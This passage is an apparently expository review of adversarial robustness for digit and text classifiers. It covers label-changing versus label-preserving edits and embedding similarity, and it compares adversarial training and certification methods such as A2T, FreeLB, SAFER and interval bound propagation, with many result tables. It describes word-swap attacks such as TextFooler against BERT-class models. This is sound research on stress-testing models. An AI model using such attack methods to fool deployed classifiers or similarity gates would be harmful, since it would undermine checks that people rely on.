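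| Classifier | Fickle attack, limit 0.3 | Fickle attack, limit 0.4 | Agreement with people, limit 0.3 | Agreement with people, limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS (a robust design by other researchers) | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

The samples are small, since only about a fifth of the automatic edits at 0.3 changed people's labels. The undefended classifier also got about half or more of the successful edits wrong, so adversarial training made an existing problem worse. But all five of the study's robust classifiers agreed with people less often than the undefended one did, under every version of the attack. When the attack changed only a few pixels, the undefended classifier agreed with people on 80% of the edits, and the robust ones agreed on 27% to 58%.

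Another classifier came with a proof that, for 87% of test images, it would output the original label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4. On the 100 automatic edits with that limit, it output the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade edits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof is correct, but its definition of a right answer is the original label, even when people now see a different digit.

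Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of classifiers with radii from 0 to 0.4. Those trained with larger radii agreed with people less often on the label-changing edits, as expected from the radius argument. But the obstinacy extended beyond the radius. A classifier trained at 0.2 had almost no protection against fickle attacks with a limit of 0.3 (6% accuracy), yet it was more obstinate than the undefended classifier on edits of that size. Even training with radii below 0.1 increased obstinacy. The radius argument can't explain this because it only covers edits within the radius. The classifiers seem to have learned to ignore changes more generally.

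They did not repeat the experiment on photographs, because nobody could yet train comparably robust classifiers for them. But they do show that the misalignment exists in photographs. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can change the image as much, measured by Euclidean distance between the pixels, as adding random noise that people can barely see.

### Why ordinary accuracy can stay high

Every classifier in the main comparison was 99% accurate on unedited digits, including those that ignore such large changes. This is possible partly because MNIST's digits are centred and straightened, so images with different labels are rarely very close together. A classifier can therefore keep the same prediction within a large radius of each training image without contradicting any of the labels.

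To also be accurate on new images, the classifier needs what Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust features, which predict the label in the dataset even after large changes to the image but do not determine the correct label. Their example is the number of bright pixels. It is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, even after every pixel changes by up to 0.4, but people do not recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels.

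They make this precise with an artificial task. The correct label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each input has these features:

- $x_1 = y/2$, which determines the correct label.
- $x_2$, which equals $y$ with probability $\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$ and $-y$ otherwise.
- $x_3, x_4, \dots$, a large number $d$ of noisy features, each with an average of only $y/\sqrt{d}$.

In the real world, $k$ is large, say 100, so $x_2$ matches the label barely more than half the time. But people who assemble datasets tend to remove unusual cases, which strengthens accidental correlations. The model represents this with $k = 1 + \alpha$ in the dataset, where $\alpha$ is small. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $x_2$ matches the label about 95% of the time.

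A classifier that looks only at the sign of $x_2$ is therefore about 95% accurate on the dataset and on new examples from the same source. It is also stable, because $x_2$ is always $+1$ or $-1$ and no change smaller than 1 can flip its sign. But changing $x_1$ by slightly more than 1/2 reverses the correct label. An attacker who may change each feature by up to 0.99 can therefore produce an obstinate example from every input, and no test on unedited data would reveal this.

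The same dataset can also produce fickleness. The full model includes a few labelling errors, so $x_1$ does not perfectly predict the recorded labels, and the most accurate classifier also uses the many noisy features. An attacker can shift each of these features by a tiny amount, on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and flip the output without changing the correct label.

This suggests that training examples should vary the features that don't matter, so that the classifier can't rely on them. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training on MNIST, classifiers became harder to make stable within a large radius, but they agreed with people more often. With large radii, they still did worse than the undefended classifier.

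Word overlap could correspond to $x_2$ in duplicate-question detection. Two questions that share most of their words are often duplicates. Changing one word hardly affects the overlap, but it can change whether the questions mean the same thing. A classifier that relied on overlap would be accurate on ordinary pairs and stable under most one-word edits, but obstinate under antonym swaps.

### Opposites are close together in text

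In text, one source of misalignment is that words with opposite meanings tend to appear in the same contexts. People write about expensive and inexpensive hotels in much the same sentences, so programs that learn word vectors from those sentences give the two words similar vectors. In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west" (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016, *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*).

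Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing vectors using 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms from two databases. Let $d$ be one minus the cosine similarity, $u$ and $w$ the original vectors of two words, and $u'$ and $w'$ the adjusted ones. The procedure minimises

$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max\big(0,\, 1 - d(u', w')\big) + \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d(u', w') + \sum_{\text{neighbours}} \max\big(0,\, d(u', w') - d(u, w)\big).$$

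The first sum pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles, and the second pulls synonyms together. The third penalises moving apart words that were close in the original space, which preserves most of the information the vectors had captured from text. Afterwards, "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were no longer among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive". The correlation between GloVe similarities and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

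TextFooler takes its candidates from counter-fitted vectors. Chen and colleagues built their synonym lists from nearest neighbours in GloVe and don't mention counter-fitting. If they used the unadjusted vectors, their lists may include some antonyms, although the minimum similarity of 0.8 would have excluded many of them.

Counter-fitting changes the vectors of individual words, whereas a classifier such as BERT computes a vector for the whole text. In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) tested whether such vectors have the same problem. They took sentences from movie reviews and used WordNet to make two versions of each, one with a word replaced by a synonym and one with a word replaced by an antonym. This gave 9,626 triples. They counted how often the synonym version's vector was nearer to the original's than the antonym version's was.

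| How the similarity was computed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Vector that BERT provides for the whole text | 42.4% | not tested |
| Average of all the word vectors | 45.2% | 42.5% |
| BERTScore, which matches up the words of the two texts | 47.0% | 45.1% |

Random guessing would score 50%, and these results are from whichever layer of the network did best. If the swaps worked as intended, more than half of the triples show distance-oracle misalignment in BERT's representation.

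Not all of the synonym swaps can have preserved the sentence's meaning. Wang and colleagues don't report a human check, and Chiang and Lee found that most of the WordNet synonyms used by another attack belonged to the wrong sense of the word. A wrong-sense synonym can easily disrupt a sentence more than an antonym does. For example, "The film is bad" is a natural sentence, unlike "The film is goodness". The true figure for valid swaps may therefore be above 42.4%, but it would have to be far higher for a single radius to separate the two kinds of edit.

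### Measurements from 2026

Newer models compute better sentence vectors than BERT, and several studies from 2026 tested whether these separate harmless edits from important ones. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, defines a "selective gap" that amounts to a local version of the alignment condition. If $E(x)$ is the vector of a text, scaled to length 1, $P(x)$ a set of edits that preserve its meaning and $C(x)$ a set that change it, the gap is

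$$\Delta^2(x) = \min_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} \lVert E(\tilde{x}) - E(x) \rVert^2 \; - \max_{\tilde{x} \in P(x)} \lVert E(\tilde{x}) - E(x) \rVert^2 .$$

A positive gap means that every meaning-changing edit moved the vector farther than every meaning-preserving edit did, so one radius could separate the two kinds of edit for that text. A model that gave every text the same vector would have a gap of zero.

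Koomullil had GPT-5 write 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits for each of 209 short questions, and three other language models checked them. The gap was positive for only 30% of questions with an OpenAI embedding model (a model that turns texts into vectors) and 20% with MPNet, an older open model. The result depended strongly on the type of edit. With the OpenAI model, the gap was positive for 84% of questions when the comparison included only synonym swaps and negations, but for 45% when it included only full paraphrases and changes to one attribute, such as a date. These subsets also contain fewer edits, which makes a positive gap more likely, because one badly placed edit is enough to prevent it.

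For paragraphs of about 110 tokens (words or parts of words), the gap was positive for all 64 texts with the OpenAI model and for 63 with MPNet. This is surprising because changing one word should matter less in a longer text. The median gap of 0.39 with the OpenAI model implies that, for at least half of the paragraphs, every meaning-changing edit had a cosine similarity to the original of about 0.8 or less. That is a large shift for changing one or two words in a paragraph, so the edits may have been more extensive than those to the short questions.

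In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) found the opposite effect of length. They inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" at random places in English and Dutch texts, so that both edits added one word. They measured how similar each edited text was to the original, and how much the similarity distributions for the two kinds of edit overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). For a Dutch model, the overlap was 0.02 on short Dutch descriptions of job skills but 0.29 on ordinary Dutch web text, which has longer sentences. For MPNet, it was at least 0.95 on every dataset. Some insertions of either kind turned MPNet's vector almost in the opposite direction, which is odd enough to suggest a fault in the setup. Random insertion also produces many ungrammatical sentences, so these results are better evidence of differences between models than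 of the effects of natural edits.

A large part of the misalignment comes from how many words the edits change. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) used nine configurations of embedding models to compare edits that reversed an instruction with edits that restated it. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it in mostly new words. With such natural edits, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did in all 180 comparisons. When Frias matched the pairs for word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more than the restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons. The embeddings therefore do reflect the change of meaning, but a large change of wording can easily outweigh it. The study used only ten original texts for each of two tasks.

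Chen and colleagues' experiments resemble the unmatched case, because only their synonym attack is allowed to replace more than one word. A fickle example may therefore be farther from the original than an obstinate one simply because more of its words were replaced.

Frias's main concern is software that accepts a rewritten text if its cosine similarity to the original is above a fixed threshold. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) analyses the same rule in semantic search, where some applications must accept paraphrases but reject near-identical sentences in which, for example, the subject and object are swapped. A similarity threshold is equivalent to a fixed radius and has the same weakness. In Frias's tests, the best threshold for pairs with high word overlap differed from the best one for pairs with low overlap by 0.11 to 0.56. One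 system accepted a rewrite that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had a similarity of 0.96 to the original.

### Information that distance does not capture

A classifier can give more weight to some directions in the vector space than to others, so it may be able to separate two kinds of edit that the overall distance between vectors doesn't distinguish.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found that cosine similarity barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms in three language models. They also trained linear probes on the models' internal vectors to sort word pairs into five groups, which were synonyms, antonyms, two other relations and unrelated words. On new words, the best probe for Llama 3.1 8B identified 98% of antonym pairs and 74% of synonym pairs. Even in a model with only 70 million parameters, the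 best probe identified 68% of antonym pairs, compared with 20% for random guessing. However, each word pair appeared in a neutral sentence such as "Consider A and B together", which makes the task easier than detecting that a swap has changed the relation between two full sentences.

Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, report a similar contrast for whole texts in seven language models. They measured how far meaning-changing edits moved the internal vector along 256 chosen directions, relative to meaning-preserving rewrites. With random directions the ratio was between 0.57 and 0.86, so the meaning-preserving rewrites moved the vector more. They then learned directions that respond to changes of meaning rather than style. This raised the ratio to between 1.05 and 2.05 on edits held out from training, and to between 0.96 and 1.76 on texts none of whose edits were used in training.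 The improvement therefore mostly carried over to new texts, although in one model the meaning-preserving rewrites still moved the vector slightly more.

### When the two sets of edits do not overlap

The radius argument shows a logical conflict only when the region where the output must stay the same contains an input with a different correct label. Training on word swaps need not create such a region. A synonym list for "expensive" can include "pricey" and leave out "inexpensive", even if the vectors for all three words are close together. Chen and colleagues define the two sets of allowed edits separately, $P(x)$ from synonyms and $C(x)$ from antonyms. If every edit in $P(x)$ really preserves the label and every edit in $C(x)$ really changes it, the sets don't overlap, so a classifier could keep its output throughout $P(x)$ and change it throughout $C(x)$.

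With clean lists, the tradeoff in text therefore depends on how training generalises and is not logically necessary. A network can become stable under synonym swaps by learning which words mean the same, or by becoming less sensitive to individual words, which also makes it miss antonyms. Training on synonym swaps rewards both solutions equally. The digit classifiers that became obstinate outside their training radius seem to have generalised in the second way.

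The logical conflict returns if the lists contain errors. When a wrong-sense synonym or a stray antonym changes the correct label, training rewards the classifier for mislabeling the edited text. Replacing many words at once carries a similar risk, because small shifts in meaning can add up. The conflict can also return when adversarial training alters the word vectors instead of the words. This trains the classifier to keep the same prediction for every vector within some radius, and if the radius around "expensive" is large enough to reach "inexpensive", no choice of word list can prevent the error.

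An increase in obstinacy after training could have either cause, and the remedies differ. Better synonym lists or a smaller radius would help if the training rewards wrong answers. If the network has learned to ignore small changes, it needs some signal that certain small changes matter.

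## Training a classifier to ignore rewording

Chen and colleagues measured the tradeoff in A2T and SAFER, and Wang and colleagues measured it in FreeLB. These methods, published between 2019 and 2021, are all forms of one-sided training, which uses only edits that are supposed to preserve the label and so gives the classifier no signal about when an edit should change it. SAFER and FreeLB made classifiers less fickle but worse at handling edits that change the label.

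### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce its average loss $L$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst allowed edit of each text:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\tilde{x} \in P(x)} L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack that looks for the edit with the highest loss, and the outer minimum trains the classifier to resist that attack. Every edit in $P(x)$ keeps the original text's label $y$. If that label is wrong for some edits, the attack is especially likely to pick them, because a good classifier has a high loss wherever the label is wrong.

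An attack on an image can follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to raise the loss. Words don't allow such small steps, since there is nothing halfway between "film" and "movie". An attack on text has to choose among whole words, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the text's length. If each of $N$ words has $M$ possible replacements, there are $(M+1)^N - 1$ edited texts, which is about 3.5 billion for ten words with eight replacements each. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) puts the median for an IMDB review at $10^{31}$.

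TextFooler and similar attacks try only a tiny fraction of the possible rewordings, but they still run the classifier many times per text. Training also has to repeat the attack regularly because the classifier keeps changing. Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison because it would have been too slow.

A fast attack can miss the edits that fool a classifier. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) used a fast attack to find typos and trained a small network to judge the sentiment of film-review sentences with up to three of them. The network's accuracy under that attack was 74.9%, but when they tried every possible combination of typos, it got only 25.8% of the sentences right in all versions. The gap was much smaller for synonym swaps (76.8% against 74.6%), where a sentence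 had at most 5,136 versions, compared with up to 1.4 million for typos.

### A2T: a faster search for word swaps

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed a word-swap attack that takes little enough compute to repeat during training. Their method, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), trains an ordinary classifier from a pre-trained model and a labelled dataset. It runs one normal epoch (a pass through the training data), then three adversarial epochs, each of which works as follows.

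1. Shuffle the training texts and start attacking them one by one.
2. For each text, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every word's vector $e_i$. The importance of a word is the size of its gradient, $I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$.
3. Going from the most important word to the least, try replacements from a stored list of nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors. Reject those with a different part of speech and those that make the whole text too dissimilar, as measured by a small sentence encoder.
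4. If the prediction flips, save the edited text with its original label. Stop attacking once the saved texts amount to 20% of the dataset.
5. Train on the original and saved texts together, giving the two losses equal weight.

Most of the time saved comes from the second step. TextFooler runs the model once per word to rank the words, whereas A2T needs only one forward and one backward pass for the whole text. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. At A2T's speed of about six seconds per review, producing the 4,000 edited reviews for one epoch would still take more than six hours on a single machine.

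The table gives attack success rates against BERT before and after A2T training. PWWS is the attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet.

| Attack used in the test | IMDB, normal training | IMDB, A2T | SNLI, normal training | SNLI, A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own attack | 42.9% | 12.7% | 53.3% | 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% | 92.2% |
| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 98.5% | 97.5% |

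A2T training helps a lot against its own attack but only a little against the looser attacks on SNLI. Some of the attacks that still succeed probably do so because their edits are mislabelled.

The results also depend on whether the test runs a new attack or reuses texts from an old one. The A2T-trained classifier was right on 94% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool normally trained BERT. But a new TextFooler attack aimed at the A2T-trained classifier succeeded on 66% of reviews. Tests that reuse old adversarial texts can therefore make training look much more effective than it is.

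Accuracy on unedited texts hardly changed, rising from 94.0% to 94.5% on IMDB and falling from 90.3% to 90.2% on SNLI. SNLI accuracy fell further, to 87.9%, in a variant where BERT suggested the replacement words. Yoo and Qi suspect that many of BERT's suggestions changed the meaning, in which case the variant trained the classifier on wrong labels.

They also found that A2T training brought BERT's representations of original and edited texts closer together for all six attacks they tried. The training is meant to do this, but its objective doesn't prevent it from also bringing texts with opposite meanings closer together.

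### FreeLB: altering the vectors instead of the words

In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) avoided searching over words by leaving the text unchanged and adding a small perturbation $\delta$ to its word vectors $X$. They argued that nobody knew how to construct label-preserving word swaps without human checks, because a word's meaning depends on its context. They assumed that the prediction should stay the same as long as $\delta$ is small.

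The inputs are a batch of labelled texts, a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of $\delta$, a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps $K$.

1. Start with a small random $\delta$.
2. Run the network on $X + \delta$ and compute the loss for the original label. A backward pass then gives two gradients, one for the network's parameters and one, $g$, for $\delta$.
3. Add $1/K$ of the parameter gradient to a running total.
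4. Move $\delta$ a distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If it is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it back to that length. In symbols, $\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\left(\delta + \alpha\, g / \lVert g \rVert\right)$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $K$ rounds, then update the parameters once using the total.

Training again produces an ordinary classifier, but it takes $K$ forward and backward passes per batch instead of one, and $K$ is often 3. "Free" refers to the parameter gradients, which require almost no extra computation because the attack needs the backward passes anyway. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an older method from image classification, takes the same steps but trains only on the final $\delta$.

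Zhu, Cheng and colleagues mainly wanted to improve accuracy rather than security. Their method, FreeLB, raised the average score of a small version of BERT from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks that includes MNLI and QQP. It also made a large RoBERTa model more stable. On three of these tasks, they measured the largest rise in loss that they could cause with a small perturbation, and the median fell by 41% to 77%.

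They describe their attack as strictly stronger than one that swaps words, because it can reach vectors that don't belong to any word. But it is strictly stronger only if the limit $\epsilon$ is large enough to include the swaps, and a limit that large may also include antonyms.

### SAFER: random synonyms and a certificate

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses random word replacements during training instead of an attack. At every training step, it replaces each word of a training text with a new random choice from that word's "perturbation set", which includes the word itself, and keeps the original label. This adds very little computation to normal training and works with any classifier.

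A word's perturbation set is broader than its synonym list. The synonym list, which defines the substitutions an attacker may make, contains words whose counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original word's vector. The perturbation set contains up to 100 of the nearest words connected to the original by a chain of synonyms, even if they are not synonyms of the original itself.

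To classify a new text $x$, SAFER generates many random rewordings of it, runs the trained network on each and outputs the most common label. Ye and colleagues call the network combined with this vote a smoothed classifier. Let $g(x,c)$ be the probability that the network gives label $c$ to a random rewording of $x$.

The certificate relies on the fact that a word and its synonym have overlapping perturbation sets. For the $i$-th word, let $r_i$ be the share of its set that also belongs to the set of its synonym, taking whichever synonym has the smallest overlap. If an attacker may replace every word, define

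$$q = 1 - \prod_i r_i .$$

At least a share $1-q$ of the random rewordings is then common to the original and any edited version, so the attacker can change each label's share of the vote by at most $q$. If $y$ is the correct label and $c$ is the most common other label, the vote cannot flip as long as

$$g(x,y) - g(x,c) - 2q > 0 .$$

Suppose a positive review gets 92% of the votes for "positive" and 8% for "negative". Two of its words have synonyms, with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other words have none. Then $q = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.28$. In the worst case "positive" falls to 64% and "negative" rises to 36%, so the review is certified with a margin of $0.92 - 0.08 - 0.56 = 0.28$. If a third word had an overlap of 0.6, $q$ would be about 0.57, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough to certify the review. The classifier might still resist every attack on it, but we couldn't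 prove that with this condition.

SAFER estimates the vote from 5,000 random rewordings and subtracts an allowance for sampling error, which limits the chance of wrongly certifying a text to 1%. With two labels, the allowance is about 0.046, so the review in the example still passes.

Choosing the size of the perturbation sets involves a tradeoff. The next table gives results for a small convolutional network on IMDB. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and has a certificate for.

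| Maximum size of perturbation set | Accuracy on unedited texts | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Larger sets overlap more, which makes certificates easier to get, but they also contain more unrelated words. In tests reported in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), SAFER's accuracy on unedited texts dropped from 96% to 82%, which the paper attributes to these unrelated words.

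With BERT, Ye and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. Normally trained BERT scored 91% on unedited reviews but only 20.1% under the TextFooler attack.

SAFER also did better than A2T in Chen and colleagues' tests on MNLI. The synonym attack succeeded on 36.6% of inputs with normally trained BERT, 21.7% after A2T training and 10.6% after SAFER training. However, SAFER training used the same synonym lists as the attack, which probably gave it an advantage.

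### Interval bound propagation

Jia et al. and Huang et al. had already produced certificates in 2019 with a different technique, interval bound propagation. It computes a range that must contain the network's output for every allowed combination of swaps.

Jia and colleagues' version starts by finding, for each word, the lowest and highest value of every coordinate among the vectors of its allowed replacements. These ranges form a box around the vectors. From the box, the method computes the lowest and highest possible value of each unit in the first layer, then does the same for the next layer and so on up to the output. If the correct label wins even with the least favourable values, the text has a certificate. Training minimises

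$$(1-\kappa)\, L(\theta, x, y) + \kappa\, u(\theta, x, y),$$

where $u$ is the resulting upper bound on the loss and $\kappa$ sets its weight.

On IMDB, a small convolutional network trained this way had a certified accuracy of 74.2%. Its accuracy was 75.0% under a strong attack, so the certified figure was within a point of the true worst-case accuracy. The same network got 7.9% under that attack after normal training and 35.2% when Jia and colleagues added four random rewordings of each review to the training data. Compared with normal training, certified training lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81% and took two to four times as long. Checking the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

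The ranges are usually wider than necessary, because the method treats coordinates as if they varied independently. Suppose a word has two allowed vectors, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and a unit adds the coordinates. The sum is 1 for both, but the box around them also contains $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so the computed range runs from 0 to 2. The next layer starts from this wider range and widens it further.

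The technique scaled poorly to large pre-trained models, mainly because its bounds get looser with depth. Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks and warned that the bounds would probably get looser with more layers. In Jia and colleagues' tests, certified accuracy was only 63.0% for a network that reads the review word by word and therefore has a long chain of computations. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* tried the technique on BERT and got no usable result, because the ranges between the bounds grow exponentially with depth.

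BERT's input format is another obstacle. Ye and colleagues point out that the technique needs one vector per word, but BERT splits many words into pieces. Two synonyms can have different numbers of pieces, so their vectors don't fit into one box. SAFER avoids both problems because it uses only the network's outputs.

### What a certificate leaves out

All four methods assume that every allowed edit keeps the original label, but they allow different edits.

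| Method | Edits assumed to keep the label | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| A2T | Every swap that passes its filters | A new attack before each adversarial epoch |
| FreeLB | Every change to the word vectors within the limit $\epsilon$ | $K$ passes per batch instead of one |
| SAFER | Every combination of words from the perturbation sets | Little in training, but 5,000 runs of the network to certify one text |
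| Interval bound propagation | Every point in the boxes, including points that match no word | Two to four times the training time |

A certificate guarantees that no combination of swaps from the listed synonyms will change the output. This is much stronger than surviving an attack, which may have missed a combination that would change it. But the certificate doesn't cover inserted or deleted words, rewritten sentences or synonyms missing from the lists. SAFER's certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier's vote, so it doesn't hold for someone who runs the network just once per text to save time.

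A certificate also doesn't establish that the original label is still correct after the swaps. In Jin and colleagues' SNLI example, replacing "kid" with "girl" makes the pair neutral, so a certificate that covers this swap guarantees an obstinate error. A classifier that gives every input the same label would also be easy to certify with interval bound propagation, and its certified accuracy would be 50% on a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

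Jia and colleagues considered a simpler way to guarantee stability by giving the same vector to all words connected by chains of neighbours. This would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They rejected the idea because it would lose too much information. SAFER's perturbation sets also follow chains of synonyms, but the size limit keeps most distant words out.

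### One-sided training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied the same idea to larger systems, including reward models, which score a language model's answers. Some still develop it for classifiers of BERT's size. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, refined PGD and FreeLB. If $\delta_i$ is the change made at step $i$ of $k$, they show that the loss on the altered vectors is approximately

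$$L(\theta, X, y) + \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises sensitivity to the changes. In PGD every weight $w_i$ is 1, while in FreeLB the weights decline from 1 to $1/k$. With five steps, the weights add up to 5 for PGD and 3 for FreeLB, which may explain why PGD improves robustness more but also lowers accuracy more. The new method learns the weights during training, which increased the time per epoch with FreeLB from 781 to 920 seconds on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

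| Training of BERT on SST-2 | Accuracy on unedited texts | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.3% | 8.1% |
| FreeLB | 92.2% | 10.0% |
| FreeLB with learned weights | 91.6% | 15.7% |
| PGD with learned weights | 89.0% | 16.1% |
| PGD with learned weights, plus TextFooler's edits of the training texts | 92.7% | 52.5% |

Altering the vectors gave little protection against word swaps, even with the improved method. Most of the gain came from training on edits made by the same attack used in the test. Zhu, Liu and colleagues consider this an information leak, because even different attacks share many replacement words.

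They also question the earlier finding that adversarial training improves both accuracy and robustness. As they increased the step size, accuracy under attack rose and accuracy on unedited texts fell, until the training stopped working. They didn't test edits that change the label, so it is unclear whether the extra robustness came with more obstinacy.

Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, leave BERT unchanged and train a small network that converts its sentence vectors into more stable ones. They make a damaged copy of each training sentence by deleting, masking or substituting synonyms for 70% of its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A contrastive loss pulls the new vectors of a sentence and its damaged copy together and pushes those of unrelated sentences apart. A second loss trains the network to reconstruct BERT's vector for the original sentence from its vector for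 the damaged copy.

Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy edits may change the meaning, and they describe their results as a measure of stability. After they deleted 70% of these words, the average cosine similarity to the original was still 0.80. That is not obviously desirable, since a caption without most of its nouns and verbs no longer describes the same scene. They also checked whether the damaged sentence's vector could still identify the original among other captions, which it did 70% of the time. This test would detect a network that gave every sentence the same vector, but not one that gave a sentence and its opposite the same vector, unless both were among the captions.

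## What training against rewording does to meaning-changing edits

BERT correctly labelled the film review "creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller" as negative. Its output changed to positive when "lastly" replaced "ultimately", but stayed negative when "satisfying" replaced "unsatisfying". The example comes from Wang and colleagues, who asked whether training a classifier to ignore swaps like the first also makes it more likely to ignore swaps like the second.

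Only two studies seem to have measured how training against rewording affects text classifiers' handling of meaning-changing edits. Wang and colleagues tested FreeLB in 2021, and Chen and colleagues tested SAFER and A2T in 2022. Both found the tradeoff, but its size varies a lot, and some of the 2022 tests don't show it.

### FreeLB and edits written by people

Wang and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB and SNLI, once normally and once with FreeLB, which trains a classifier to keep its output when its word vectors change slightly. They then measured accuracy on two sets of edited texts, one edited by TextFooler and the other a human-written contrast set.

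| Model and dataset | TextFooler's edits, normal training | TextFooler's edits, FreeLB | Contrast set, normal training | Contrast set, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 88.7% | 91.9% | 89.8% | 87.7% |
| BERT, SNLI | 48.6% | 56.1% | 73.0% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 93.9% | 95.2% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 55.1% | 58.1% | 75.2% | 74.6% |

In all four comparisons, FreeLB improved accuracy on TextFooler's edits and reduced it on the contrast set. The drops are small, so their consistent direction is the best evidence. The IMDB contrast set has 488 reviews, so BERT's drop is about ten reviews and RoBERTa's is two.

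The comparison may also favour normal training. Its contrast-set results are identical to those in a later table, for which Wang and colleagues tried five learning rates and kept the result that was best on the contrast set itself. They don't say whether they did the same for FreeLB. If they didn't, part of the drop comes from comparing a best result with a typical one.

The gains on TextFooler's edits are also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues reused a fixed set of edited texts instead of attacking each classifier anew. Normally trained BERT already got 88.7% of the edited IMDB texts right, so the results don't show how much FreeLB protects against an attacker who can query the classifier.

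To find out what had gone wrong, Wang and colleagues looked at IMDB reviews that BERT classified correctly after normal training but not after FreeLB. One reviewer remembers the Muppets fondly from childhood and hopes children will appreciate their early work, but writes that this film causes "dizziness in my head". The review is negative overall, but most of its emotional words are positive, and the FreeLB version labelled it positive. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model treated the few negative phrases as noise. This is plausible, but a single review can't establish it.

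### Fifteen epochs of SAFER

Chen and colleagues trained classifiers for 15 epochs with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with listed synonyms at every training step. After each epoch, they ran the synonym and antonym attacks. On MNLI, the synonym attack's success rate against BERT fell from 36% to 11%, while the antonym attack's rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the synonym rate fell from 31% to 10% and the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%.

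The next table compares the final success rates with those after normal training and after A2T, which trains on word swaps that an attack has found. MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) is a small dataset of sentence pairs from news stories, each labelled by whether the two sentences mean the same thing.

| Model and dataset | Synonym attack: normal | A2T | SAFER | Antonym attack: normal | A2T | SAFER |
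|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 36.6% | 21.7% | 10.6% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 30.9% | 19.8% | 10.0% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| BERT, QQP | 21.2% | 14.7% | 4.8% | 44.9% | 36.3% | 50.1% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 18.9% | 13.0% | 4.9% | 40.5% | 42.4% | 46.1% |
| BERT, MRPC | 8.2% | not tested | 3.2% | 67.8% | not tested | 77.2% |
| BERT, SNLI | 27.5% | not tested | 4.2% | 69.9% | not tested | 72.1% |

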